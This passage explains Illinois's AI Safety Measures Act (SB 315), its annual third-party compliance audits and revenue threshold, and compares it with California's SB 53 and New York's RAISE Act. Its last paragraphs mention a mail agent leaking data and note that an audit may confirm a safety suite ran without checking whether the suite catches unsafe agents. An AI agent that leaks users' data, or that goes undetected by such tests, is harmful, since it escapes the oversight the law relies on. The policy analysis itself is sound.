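Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires the largest developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the Act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to disclose safety practices and report incidents, but neither requires an annual independent audit.

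The bill's main duties apply to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, according to a summary the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary wrote before the governor signed it. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's text defines catastrophic risk in terms of harms such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A single leak by a mail agent would be far below that level, and most companies that release such agents would not meet the revenue threshold.

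Even for a developer that the Act covers, a compliance audit doesn't necessarily test the harness. If the developer's framework requires only that it run a safety suite before each release, the auditor can confirm that it did so without learning whether the suite can detect an unsafe agent. A developer that wants the audit to cover this too can write the control agents into its framework, with a maximum miss rate for each hazard, and the auditor would then have to check those results.
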